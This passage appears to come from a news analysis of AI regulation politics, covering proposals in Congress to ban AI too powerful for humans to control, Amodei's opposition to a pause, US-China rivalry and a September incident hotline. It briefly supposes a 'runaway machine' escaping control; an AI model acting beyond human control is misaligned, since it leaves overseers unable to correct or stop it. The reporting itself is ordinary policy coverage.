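A law would solve that problem, but Congress hasn't passed one, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that this could change when the Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a ban or a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. Critics on the other side distrust regulators, and Freedom Bunker quotes one of them, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complaining that Amodei has no plan for making sure officials use their new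 powers well.

A limit in one country could also encourage companies in another to overtake it. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while it continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips. China has a reason to refuse an agreement that would preserve America's lead. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

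The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks, which Axios describes in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway machine for an attack by the other. But the hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, and if one failed to report an incident, the other would have to find out through its spies.
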